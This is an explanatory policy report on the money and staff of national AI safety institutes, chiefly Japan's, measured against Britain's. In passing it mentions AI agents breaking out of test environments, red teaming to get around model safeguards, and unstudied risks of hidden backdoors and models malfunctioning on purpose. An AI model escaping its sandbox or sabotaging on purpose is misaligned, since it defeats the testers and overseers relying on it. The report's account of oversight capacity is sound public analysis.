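# Budgets and Staff of the AI Safety Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India

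## What the institutes were set up to do, and how to tell whether they were resourced for it

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests the risks of AI systems, usually without power to regulate them. Britain opened the first in November 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India each set up or named their own, most of them inside an existing agency, university or ministry. Because the host employs the institute's staff or holds its money, outsiders cannot easily tell how much money and how many people the institute received, or whether they are enough for the testing the government announced.

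### From Bletchley to five institutes

The idea of a national AI safety institute took hold around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, when Britain and the United States both announced one. Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year*, their account of the British institute's beginnings, that world leaders at the summit concluded that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were worried about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of private companies build these models, and governments had little means of examining them independently. The Japanese Cabinet Office's draft slides on strengthening Japan's institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), trace it to an instruction that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave in December 2023. The institute opened two months later.

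A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, turned AI safety institutes from a few national projects into something like an international norm. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety through institutes and similar public bodies. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia signed, but India did not. Later that year, ten governments and blocs formed an international network. The Seoul statement set no minimum budget or staff, so a government could meet the expectation by setting up a new laboratory or by renaming an existing one.

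Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute in May 2024. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. India announced one in January 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of its electronics and IT ministry. Australia announced one in November 2025 within its industry department and planned for it to start work in early 2026.

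The institutes promised different things. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes an organisation that studies and promotes evaluation methods and standards, serves as an information hub and works with its foreign counterparts. Japan's Cabinet Office groups the world's institutes by strategy. It says Britain and the United States build the ability to test inside government, while Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source software and the research community to produce guidance that companies can apply. The grouping is rough, and the officials who drew it up were arguing for a Japanese model that would take the best of each. It still matters for judging resources, because thirty people may be plenty for an institute that promised guidance but far too few for one that promised to examine frontier models before their release.

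### What it takes to test a frontier model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. For example, to test whether a new model could break into a company's computer network with little human help, engineers build a mock network with deliberate weaknesses and connect the model to it through software that carries out the model's commands and logs the results. They run the test many times, because the same model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and they score how far it gets. Specialists in network intrusion choose the weaknesses and judge whether success on the mock network would carry over to a real target. Other testers may do red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave, for instance by finding prompts that get around its developer's safeguards.

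Testers need access to a model before they can evaluate it, and for a pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before the model's release, they generally depend on the developer's consent. Even in Britain that consent is voluntary. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and has no guarantee of seeing new models before release. In the autumn of 2026 the institute lost access to new models from the leading American developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite press reports that the White House had asked the developers to withhold the models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. If the best-funded institute can lose access at a foreign government's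 request, a smaller one cannot expect a bigger budget to secure it.

An institute with no agreement with any developer can still test models fairly close to the frontier, if it has the machines and the people. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

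Computing power matters more than it did when most tests were lists of questions, because a model working through a long task uses it at every step. A tester who stops the attempt early to save money may record a failure where a longer run would have succeeded. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in mid-2026 that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models in this way and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For a poorly funded institute, this is a worse problem than running fewer tests, because the tests it can afford will tend to make models look safer than they are. Britain addresses the problem with public hardware, and the institute's *About* page lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing facilities.

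Engineers who can build and run such tests are scarce, and AI companies want them too. According to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, the British institute approached the Commission in 2024 because it wanted some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has attracted them while paying less than the private sector. Software is easier to obtain, because the institute gives away Inspect, its framework for writing and running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. A small institute therefore has less software to build, but it still needs people who know which tests to write and how to interpret the results.

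Testing also requires subject experts, because an engineer who can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons may not know whether its answers would help someone make one. It requires vetted staff and secure facilities too, since such answers can be dangerous to circulate and an unreleased model is a valuable trade secret. The computers also need to be isolated, because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of recent incidents includes AI agents that broke out of their test environments.

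A few people can write guidance without access to a confidential model or a large computing budget. They can read the research, consult companies, draft a document and revise it a year later. Japan's institute did this work from the start, publishing a guide to what an evaluation should cover and another on how to conduct red teaming. In April 2026, officials in Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that institutes in other countries had dedicated test facilities and computing power and examined frontier models in advance, whereas Japan's had been unable to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself. They blamed a shortage of people and money, and said that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies. The officials were arguing for expansion, so they had a reason to exaggerate the problem. But the same government had set the institute's budget, and admitting the shortfall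 did nothing for its prestige.

### The British yardstick

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It started with a budget of £100 million, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. In May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, its *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 researchers. In April, the team had tested publicly available frontier models on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous action. By September 2025, the institute had about 200 staff, including 90 specialists, and a target of 300, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year.

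HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promises the institute an additional £120 million. The Treasury described another item in the same package as "per year" but gave this one as a single sum, so the money may cover several years and may raise the £66 million annual budget by much less than £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million; at that rate, the current annual budget is about $89 million.

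With its funding, the UK institute evaluated more than 30 models in the two years from November 2023, or about 15 a year, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls the testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The government is praising its own institute, but the American and Japanese figures are consistent with the claim.

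The £66 million also funds work beyond testing, such as research on how AI systems influence people and how to keep control of misaligned ones, so an institute that only tested models could manage on less. The May 2024 figure is arguably a fairer comparison for a small institute. It suggests that about 30 well-funded, full-time researchers can test public models in several fields and publish the results. An institute with about 30 staff may therefore be able to do testing, but this depends heavily on their roles and skills and how much of the week they work there.

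The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Japan's Cabinet Office put the center's staff at about 30, using information from 2024, while another official Japanese paper published within days put it at about 60.

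### Four questions for each institute

A discrepancy of that size between two papers from one government is a warning about figures of this kind. They mix dates, and they mix people who do the work every day with people who lend their names to it. Four questions help to sort them out:

1. Did a legislature appropriate the money, or did the government only announce it?
2. Was the money new, and did the government reserve it for the institute?
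3. How many people work there full time, and who employs them?
4. Can the institute test a model itself?

An appropriation is money that a legislature has authorised for a purpose. An announcement comes earlier and is less binding, and the sum an institute spends may differ from both. The British government, for example, announced its extra £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. Japan has paid for much of its institute's growth through supplementary budgets, which the legislature passes during the financial year on top of the regular one, with no promise of renewal. This makes the money easier to spend on computers than on permanent jobs for engineers.

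Even an appropriated sum may include little or no new money for the institute. A government can give an existing research centre a second title and count the grant the centre already held. It can also quote the budget of a whole national AI programme, of which the institute receives only a small share. Only money that is both new and reserved for the institute counts as added funding.

Staff numbers need the most unpacking. Headcount is the number of people; full-time equivalent is the number of full-time jobs that their hours add up to. The two part company when people hold concurrent posts, meaning posts held alongside another job. Secondment, a fixed-term loan of an employee by one organisation to another, raises a different difficulty, since a person on secondment may work at the institute all week and still belong to someone else. Imagine an institute that announces a staff of 12:

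| Staff | Headcount | Time at the institute | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's own employees | 4 | five days a week | 4 |
| On secondment from ministries | 3 | five days a week | 3 |
| In concurrent posts | 5 | one day a week | 1 |
| Total | 12 | | 8 |

The institute has 12 people, whose combined working time equals that of eight full-time staff. Other employers could recall all but four of them. If the ministries recall their three officials after a year and send no replacements, headcount falls by a quarter, to nine, and working time falls by more than a third, to five. An institute can use secondments and part-time posts in good faith. The AI Security Institute also takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts, and a loan from an intelligence agency or a national laboratory may be the only way to get a particular expert. These arrangements become a problem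 when they account for most of a small staff. Japan's official total of 31 includes concurrent posts, and the secondments its government planned in 2026 were to last one to two years, which is a short time to learn to build evaluations and then use that skill.

It can be hard to tell from an institute's publications whether it can test a model itself. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that it developed and released an open-source tool for evaluating AI systems in September 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office says that NEC and other contractors developed what appears to be the same tool, and that the institute published it under its own name. Commissioning a tool is a reasonable use of public money. An institute on the hub-and-spoke pattern, in which a small central office commissions or coordinates work at other institutions, may never intend to do anything else. But if a developer offers a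 new model two weeks before its release, testing has to start at once, and an institute without its own engineers and computing power must first find a partner that has both.

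## Japan, 2024 to 2025: about 30 people inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency

Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 as a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. It reached full operation in April. In *AI 規制について*, a seminar talk on AI regulation, deputy director Kenji Hiramoto (2024) called it a backstage organisation that gives technical support to the parts of government that make the rules but makes none itself. IPA was chosen partly because it already had a security centre whose surveys covered AI, Hiramoto (2024) explained in *当日寄せられたご質問と回答*, his answers to the audience's questions. Some people hold posts in both the institute and the security centre.

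Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, including the Cabinet Office, the National Police Agency and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture. Five related organisations also take part: IPA, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, and the national laboratories for communications and for industrial technology. The institute signed partnership agreements with all five in August 2024 to carry out research and surveys together.

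The director, Akiko Murakami, started as a researcher at IBM Japan and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. Murakami kept an executive post there after taking over the institute. *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介* (Murakami, 2024), a set of trade fair slides, describes the two jobs as concurrent. By June 2025 Murakami was also group chief data officer of the parent company, Sompo Holdings, according to an overview by the institute (J-AISI, 2025). Hiramoto also heads IPA's digital infrastructure centre, so two of the three people who run the institute hold another senior post. The third, Hideyuki Teraoka, came from the communications ministry.

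### What "virtual organization" means

In its annual report of March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization". The report does not define the term, but the institute's structure makes the meaning fairly clear. The institute has a director and a secretariat, while many of the people and most of the research facilities it relies on belong to other organisations. Each of those organisations has its own computer systems and rules on who may see what.

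A council of ministries, led by the Cabinet Office, sets government policy on AI safety. Below it, a steering committee under Murakami reviews the institute's own plans. The committee's rules, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), provide for a committee meeting about once a month and a working-level meeting of officials about once a week. If a matter needs coordination between ministries, the secretariat must ask the Cabinet Office for help. IPA has its own two oversight bodies.

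The institute writes that different information rules and layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly and flexibly. It contrasts this with Britain, which put policy and technical decisions together in one department. If a developer sends the institute a confidential warning about a flaw in its model, a RIKEN researcher and an engineer on loan from a company can't both start work on it right away. The secretariat first has to find a system that both may use and check that both employers' rules allow it. If the response involves the police and the defence ministry, officials from each have to agree. These steps are normal in government, but they can delay a response when a new model may be weeks from release.

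The institute had made the same complaint in almost the same words a year earlier, in its first annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025). It proposed a new shared information system then, but the problem remained in 2026.

### About 30 people, and no full-time figure

Hiramoto put the staff at 25 or 26 in July 2024. By January 2025 the institute counted about 30, including part-timers, and it gave the same figure in March 2026. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31, including people from IPA and RIKEN who hold concurrent posts. The institute's estimate of the British institute's staff rose from about 100 to about 200 between its two annual reports, while its own staff hardly changed.

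Neither the Cabinet Office nor the institute gives a full-time equivalent, which could be well below the headcount of 31. If ten of the 31 came in one day a week and the rest worked full time, the institute would have the equivalent of 23 full-time staff. If 20 came in one day a week, it would have 15. Secondments add to the uncertainty, because J-AISI's overview describes the secretariat as including "many seconded personnel from government and private companies". The institute wants more secondees, and in its first annual report it presented exchanges with the private sector as a way to obtain key people in policy, technology and international negotiation.

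Few of the 30 can be testers. The secretariat has six teams, which cover strategy and planning, evaluation frameworks, technology, security, international standards, and the use of AI in industry. An even split would give each about five people. Only the technology team lists technical verification among its duties, and it also carries out surveys, writes technical guides and deals with foreign counterparts. Five of the six teams list some form of international coordination. The British team of May 2024 was a similar size but consisted of researchers.

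### The 380 million yen, and the money nobody can separate out

Officials attribute only 380 million yen to the institute for this period, or about $2.5 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's slides. The money came from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. It amounts to about 12 million yen, or $80,000, for each of the 31 people, which would be little if it had to cover salaries, contractors and computing.

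The money probably paid for a project that the economy ministry described in January 2025 in a plan for supplementary funds, *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025). The plan gives no amount, but the budget and the recipient are the same. Under it, the Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, which passes it to IPA as an operating grant, and the institute contracts out part of the work to companies. There are three tasks:

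- building up cooperation with foreign institutes
- surveying AI safety policies, tools and rules in Japan and abroad
- drawing general lessons about evaluation from other ministries' AI projects, for use in the institute's guides

The plan assigns contractors a part in all three and runs to March 2026. It contains no testing of frontier models.

The project was one of seven that shared 14.01 billion yen for research and verification on the safety of generative AI, according to the Cabinet Office decision that divided the money, *令和６年度補正予算措置分 研究開発と Society 5.0 との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2025). If the 380 million yen was the institute's allotment, it received less than 3 percent of the total. The safety label was applied loosely, since one of the other projects aimed to automate offshore fish farming with generative AI. Another project was close to the institute's own field. In *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発構想*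 (2025), the economy ministry planned research into core techniques for evaluating and managing AI safety, and routed the money through NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology, to companies, universities and national laboratories. Much of Japan's money for research on evaluation methods therefore bypassed its AI safety institute.

Regular funding is harder to trace. The Cabinet Office's summary of AI spending for fiscal 2024, *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和６年度予算）*, has no line for the institute, which had opened weeks before the year began. The following year's summary, *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, names the institute as the central body for AI safety but has no line for it either. That summary lists 600 million yen under AI safety, but the three items there add up to 240 million yen. All three belong to the communications ministry and cover research on AI governance, a survey of online disinformation,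 and digital literacy.

| Budget | All AI measures | For AI risk or safety | Shown for the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, regular | ¥117.6 billion | ¥680 million | no line |
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | ¥165.3 billion | ¥14.01 billion | ¥380 million |
| Fiscal 2025, regular | ¥196.9 billion | ¥600 million | no line |

The supplementary total comes from the Cabinet Office's later summary, *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*. The institute's 380 million yen appears in the slides of April 2026.

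The institute could have had regular funding without a line of its own, because officials left out of these totals any spending whose AI share they could not isolate. The 2024 summary gives the operating grants of national research agencies as an example, and IPA's operating grant probably falls under the same exception. That grant presumably pays for the institute's offices and the IPA employees who work there, but the budget summaries do not show how much of it goes to them. The pay of people on loan and the cost of research at the partner institutes are also missing. The institute must therefore have cost more than 380 million yen a year, perhaps much more, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest was new money.

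In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry to pay the institute a stable operating grant. The request also suggests that the institute's regular funding was insufficient.

### Guides for companies, and a tool from contractors

With these resources, the institute mostly wrote. Its main publications up to November 2025 were:

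- **September 2024:** a guide to evaluating AI systems, with examples of risks, items to check, and advice on who should do it and when. A revision in March 2025 extended it to systems that handle images and other media as well as text.
- **September 2024:** a guide to red teaming. The March 2025 revision added detailed procedures and reports, based on a trial with a prototype AI system.
- **March 2025:** a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, and a guidebook on data quality.
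- **September 2025:** an open-source evaluation tool with its own datasets.
- **October 2025:** a report on the specific ways in which AI systems may harm society.

The institute then published guides to handling AI incidents and to the job of chief AI officer in early 2026. It also helped update the government's AI guidelines for business, worked on international standards, and compared Japan's guidelines term by term with the American framework for AI risk management so that companies could relate the two. In its first year, its staff gave talks or appeared on panels 60 times in Japan. This is a respectable amount of work for about 30 people, some of them part-time.

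The tool came closest to testing. To follow the guides, a company first had to turn their advice into specific questions and datasets, which took expertise and much trial and error. The tool supplies these ready-made, and companies can adapt its code to their own systems. It appears to be the tool that NEC and other contractors built, which automatically checks, among other things, whether an AI system produces harmful information. In October 2025 the institute brought together about ten companies to suggest improvements.

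A dataset also came from outside the AI Safety Institute. According to the Cabinet Office, the National Institute of Informatics built it to make the output of Japanese-language models safer and more appropriate, and the AI Safety Institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The dataset might have reached fewer people otherwise, but neither it nor the tool shows that the AI Safety Institute's own staff could build such things.

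On 29 October 2025 the institute also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, an American frontier AI developer. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main points covers sharing information and good practice on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and exchanging views on the direction of AI, but not access to unreleased models.

### Why it did not test models itself

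In April 2026 the Cabinet Office concluded that a shortage of people and money had left the institute producing only guidance. It also found that the institute had failed to take charge of the AI safety work at Japan's national laboratories, which have expertise in the field. The institute only used what the laboratories produced, and had recently begun to hire companies. It had done no work on whether a model might contain a hidden backdoor, malfunction on purpose or steer its users' political views.

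The economy ministry, which oversees IPA, had reached much the same conclusion in January. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), it wrote that the institute's staff and budget had been weak since its founding and that its work on safety and security was therefore insufficient. This was a plan for spending new money, so the ministry had the same reason as the Cabinet Office to stress the institute's past weaknesses. "Only guidance" is too harsh in any case, because the institute had also run its red-teaming trial and taken part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts. But the institute's own annual report supports the critics' central point, because it describes an in-house ability to evaluate AI as something the institute will start to build.

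Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the government had asked the institute to do. The economy ministry's January 2025 plan listed its provisional duties as studying standards and evaluation methods and working with foreign institutes. Its only testing duty was to consider whether to prepare a test environment. About 30 people and a few hundred million yen were roughly enough for this work, but became inadequate once officials began to measure the institute against Britain's.

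The institute's own account, published a week before the Cabinet Office's slides, is more favourable. The institute acknowledges that it is small beside its American, British and European counterparts but says it "brings together experts and undertakes cutting-edge activities". It attributes its difficulty in hiring to a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, made worse by limits on civil servants' pay and conditions. Unlike the two ministries, it does not list a small budget among its problems.

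The flat headcount could mean that the institute lacked money for more posts, or that good engineers would not take its posts at the salaries on offer. A larger budget would fix the first problem. In the second case, more money would mostly go to contractors, as much of the supplementary money already did. The institute was recruiting in July 2024 and was still doing so in early 2025, which suggests that pay was at least part of the problem, but it has not said how many posts it failed to fill. The ruling party's committee seems to have believed both explanations. Along with the stable grant, it recommended in December 2025 that the institute be free to hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, at salaries above those of national civil servants.

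## Japan since December 2025: 8.8 billion yen and a target of 200 staff

In December 2025 the Japanese government decided that its institute should test AI models itself, as Britain's does. It set aside 8.8 billion yen, about 23 times the 380 million yen that officials had attributed to the institute a year earlier. Within weeks it had a date for transferring the money. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also called for a staff of 200, but in March 2026 the institute still had about 30 people.

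### The decisions of December 2025

The government and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) both prepared the expansion. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) lists a meeting on 26 November at which the party's subcommittee on AI and web3 heard from the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, about strengthening the institute. On 10 December the Cabinet Office showed the party a draft of the AI Basic Plan, the first overall plan for the government's AI policy. The draft called for the institute to "immediately" double its staff of roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). A week before the prime minister spoke, the government was therefore already planning for about 60 staff.

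On 19 December the subcommittee issued an emergency proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). The subcommittee wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before release. The institute would at first do this with other public agencies and private organisations, and later build the capacity to do it alone. The subcommittee also wanted the institute to get better at evaluating AI's role in cyber attack and defence. To meet these goals, it asked for 60 staff soon, officials on loan from every ministry, higher pay and steadier funding.

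Takaichi spoke the same day to the AI Strategy Headquarters, the government body that directs AI policy. The second of her six instructions was to strengthen the institute. She told the ministers for AI and the economy to bring in people from all ministries, industry and universities, and to aim for 200 staff, on a par with Britain. The government adopted the Basic Plan four days later, on 23 December. According to the economy ministry, the plan calls for fundamentally strengthening the institute, including its ability to evaluate AI models.

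The supplementary budget preceded the target of 200 staff. In November the Cabinet had approved the economic package behind it, and the party's proposal of 19 December treated the budget as settled. Officials had probably sized it for an institute of about 60 people. Takaichi's instruction, as the Cabinet Office quotes it, gave no sum or date for reaching 200.

### Staff targets of 60, 100 and 200

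The three figures come from different people and fall due at different times:

| Target | Who set it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 60 staff | the government, in the draft Basic Plan, and the ruling party | at once; fiscal 2026 on the official roadmap |
| 100 staff | the Cabinet Office, in its roadmap of April 2026 | about fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029 |
| 200 staff | Prime Minister Takaichi | none |

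Japan's Cabinet Office quoted Takaichi's instruction to expand the institute to 200 staff, but left that target off the roadmap in the same slides. The roadmap shows staff rising from 60 to 100, which implies about 20 more people a year. At that pace, the institute would reach 200 in fiscal 2033. Britain's institute was already that size when Takaichi gave the instruction.

None of the three targets specifies full-time staff. The institute's current total of 31 includes people in concurrent posts, so the government could reach 60 partly by adding more concurrent posts. The party may have foreseen this, because its proposal asks for arrangements that include full-time staff based at the institute.

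### Where the 8.8 billion yen goes

At the exchange rates in the Cabinet Office's slides, 8.8 billion yen is about $59 million, or £44 million. That is two thirds of what the British institute receives in a year, but Japan provided it only once.

The Cabinet Office's summary of the supplementary budget shows the strengthening of the institute only as an unspecified part of 34.1 billion yen, and the same 34.1 billion appears under other headings. The figure of 8.8 billion comes from the April 2026 slides and from an earlier set, the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* (2026). According to the earlier set, the Cabinet Office was to transfer the money to the economy ministry on 30 January, and the ministry would then pass it to IPA, the institute's host.

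Two project plans that the ministry wrote in January show where the money goes next. Under the plan that the economy ministry devoted to the institute's "fundamental" strengthening, IPA receives an operating grant and the institute hires companies. The results are due by March 2027:

- a guide to developing and using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction
- a tool for evaluating the risks specific to such systems
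- three datasets and a program for evaluating AI models
- a scheme for certifying AI systems

Companies are to do the research on agent security, build the tool, create the datasets, write the evaluation program and study how certification could work. This apparently leaves the institute's staff to draft the guide, run the working groups and supervise the contracts.

The datasets are the part closest to testing. Each has a training set of questions and answers, which developers can use to improve their models, and a test set of very similar questions. Possible subjects include bias, false information, data leaks, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and fields such as health care and law. Such tests are useful for checking ordinary products, especially in Japanese, which foreign developers may test less thoroughly. But a model trained on similar questions can score well without becoming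 safer in other situations. The tests are also much simpler than giving an agent a mock computer network and seeing how far it can break in.

The other plan, *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), splits the economy ministry's money into two grants, one to IPA and one to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a national laboratory. AIST spends its share on research into the safety of robots that work beside people or help them in daily life, some of it through contracts and joint research with universities, companies and other research bodies. It is to try out its methods on four products or services by March 2027 and give its reports to the institute.

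IPA's share under this plan pays for the institute's working groups with companies, an update of the government's AI guidelines for business, and contact with foreign institutes. The robotics group has chosen two cases to study: a robot that takes orders and delivers them in a café, and a small vehicle that drives itself on public roads while a person monitors it remotely. The institute's strategy and international teams are to do much of the coordinating themselves, so some of this money probably supports its own staff.

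The 8.8 billion yen was new money reserved for the institute's purposes, but the government did not give all of it to the institute. AIST's grant never reaches the institute, and much of the money in the first plan goes on to contractors. Neither plan gives an amount in yen for any recipient, so the institute's share is unknown. The amount left for its own engineers and equipment could be a small part of the total.

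The two plans also contain less frontier testing than the December announcements suggested. The Cabinet Office lists a dedicated test environment and computing power among the purposes of the 8.8 billion yen, but neither plan lists computers as a deliverable. For frontier models, the Cabinet Office lists only a study of how to evaluate them in advance. The economy ministry says the first plan aims to increase private investment in AI by giving companies guides, tools and benchmarks they can trust. That aim is reasonable for an economy ministry, but it leads to different work from checking whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

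### Funding that ends in March 2027

A one-off budget suits equipment and contracts with companies better than permanent jobs, which need funding every year. If an engineer costs the institute 15 million yen a year in pay and overheads, thirty more engineers would cost 450 million yen a year, about 5 percent of the 8.8 billion. The institute could easily afford them in 2026, but both project plans end in March 2027, and the supplementary budget includes no commitment to fund them after that. Fixed-term contracts would partly solve the problem, although an engineer with an offer from an AI company has little reason to accept one year of secure pay.

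The regular budget for fiscal 2026, which began in April, did little to fill the gap. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts all AI measures at 502.7 billion yen, up from 196.9 billion the year before. One project to develop AI models for robots receives 387.3 billion of this. AI governance, the heading that covers safety, receives 1.1 billion, or 0.2 percent, and the items listed there do not mention the institute. But the list is selective, and it again leaves out spending where officials could not separate out the AI share. The institute probably still receives some regular money through IPA.

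The Cabinet Office had asked for more. Its summary of the ministries' requests for fiscal 2026 includes 680 million yen for new work, mainly by the institute and related bodies, on the secure use of AI agents. In the final budget, two other items take up about 900 million of the 1.1 billion yen for governance, which leaves too little for the full 680 million. The first project plan covers the same subject and describes the institute's strengthening as brought forward, so officials may have moved the work into the supplementary budget. If they did, part of the 8.8 billion yen replaced regular funding that the institute might otherwise have received.

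### Thirteen officials on loan

The government's quickest way to add people was to borrow them. In mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to send officials to the institute, from April if possible and by about July at the latest. It planned for 13, mostly assistant directors or section chiefs, who would stay for one to two years. The number was still under discussion in April. Japan's Cabinet Office divided them by task:

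| Task | Officials |
|---|---|
| Running the institute: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and outside relations | 3 |
| Working with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveying how AI is used, including improper uses | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

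None of these descriptions mentions testing a model. The three security officials come closest, but even if all three were testers, the other ten would be doing other work. The government may have had good reasons for this, since an institute about to sign many contracts needs people who understand public procurement, and a health ministry official can help it write guidelines that hospitals will follow. But these people take other work off the institute's engineers and don't add to the number of engineers.

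If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have about 44 people. It would need 16 more to reach 60, and most of its new testers would have to come from those 16. The Cabinet Office says the institute is hiring AI engineers, with a focus on researchers, but does not say how many it has recruited. The first secondees could return to their ministries from April 2027, just after the project plans end. Unless the ministries send replacements, the institute could lose borrowed staff and project money at almost the same time.

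### Higher pay, a second ministry and regular grants

The party's December 2025 proposal addressed these weaknesses. Raising salaries above civil-service levels was the easiest change, because IPA is a separate public agency with its own pay rules. In January the Cabinet Office assigned the economy ministry and IPA to adjust those rules, and listed this as a short-term measure.

The party also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility with the economy ministry for the institute's work. The Cabinet Office already leads the council that sets policy on AI safety, but its money has to go through the economy ministry to reach IPA. Shared responsibility would presumably let it fund the institute more directly. It might also make coordination between ministries easier, though it would add another overseer to an institute that already has many. Parliament would have to amend the law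 to make this change.

The remaining request, for stable operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, matters most for permanent jobs. Rules allowing higher pay are of little use if the institute cannot count on money for salaries. In January the Cabinet Office treated regular funding and the change in the law as medium- to long-term matters, but in April it wrote that officials needed to examine both by about the end of spring.

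They had apparently not settled these questions by 19 May, when the Liberal Democratic Party published its white paper on AI. The party again asked for more staff, more secondees, flexible high salaries and a secure financial base, and referred to its December proposal. It also wanted the institute to do more, by helping the education ministry prepare guidelines for companies that supply AI to schools, and by helping banks and operators of essential infrastructure defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

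The institute already had many duties. The Cabinet Office's April plan has it evaluating models, creating benchmarks for several industries, collecting reports of AI incidents, supporting government investigations under Japan's AI law and advising on certification. With 60 people, it could give each of these duties only limited attention. When officials and experts met in March to discuss how to strengthen the institute, one of the main comments was that it should set priorities to suit its resources and timetable.

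Two smaller measures in the April plan could help with testing. The Cabinet Office wants to use Japan's security clearance system to protect sensitive information. Developers would probably expect such protection before sharing an unreleased model. The Cabinet Office also wants to organise the institute so that working there helps a researcher's career, which could attract people from universities and national laboratories even if the institute cannot match company salaries.

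### Three teams, and no frontier evaluation by July 2026

*JAI-Trust* (Murakami, 2026), a set of slides from 21 May, put the staff at about 30 as of March, with plans to grow to about 60. The slides present Britain's institute as the model for an organisation that can evaluate AI itself. Murakami argued for hands-on testing of models like Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from public release because it could carry out cyber attacks, and noted that Britain's institute was already testing a range of models. For the Japanese institute, Murakami listed the steps towards building an evaluation environment, with the new safety benchmark as its foundation.

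By 1 July the institute had merged its six teams into three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. If it still had about 30 people, split evenly, each team would have about ten, twice as many as before. A larger evaluation team could keep several people on one test instead of spreading them across separate teams, but the merger added no engineers. J-AISI does not give the size of each team, and the slides include no total headcount, so they do not show how many secondees and new employees had arrived.

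Management had grown too. Three deputy directors and an executive officer for strategy and governance now served under Murakami, who still held senior posts at Sompo. The main products in the July slides were all guidance on subjects from red teaming to the job of chief AI officer. Neither the July slides nor Murakami's slides list an evaluation of a frontier model by the institute's own staff.

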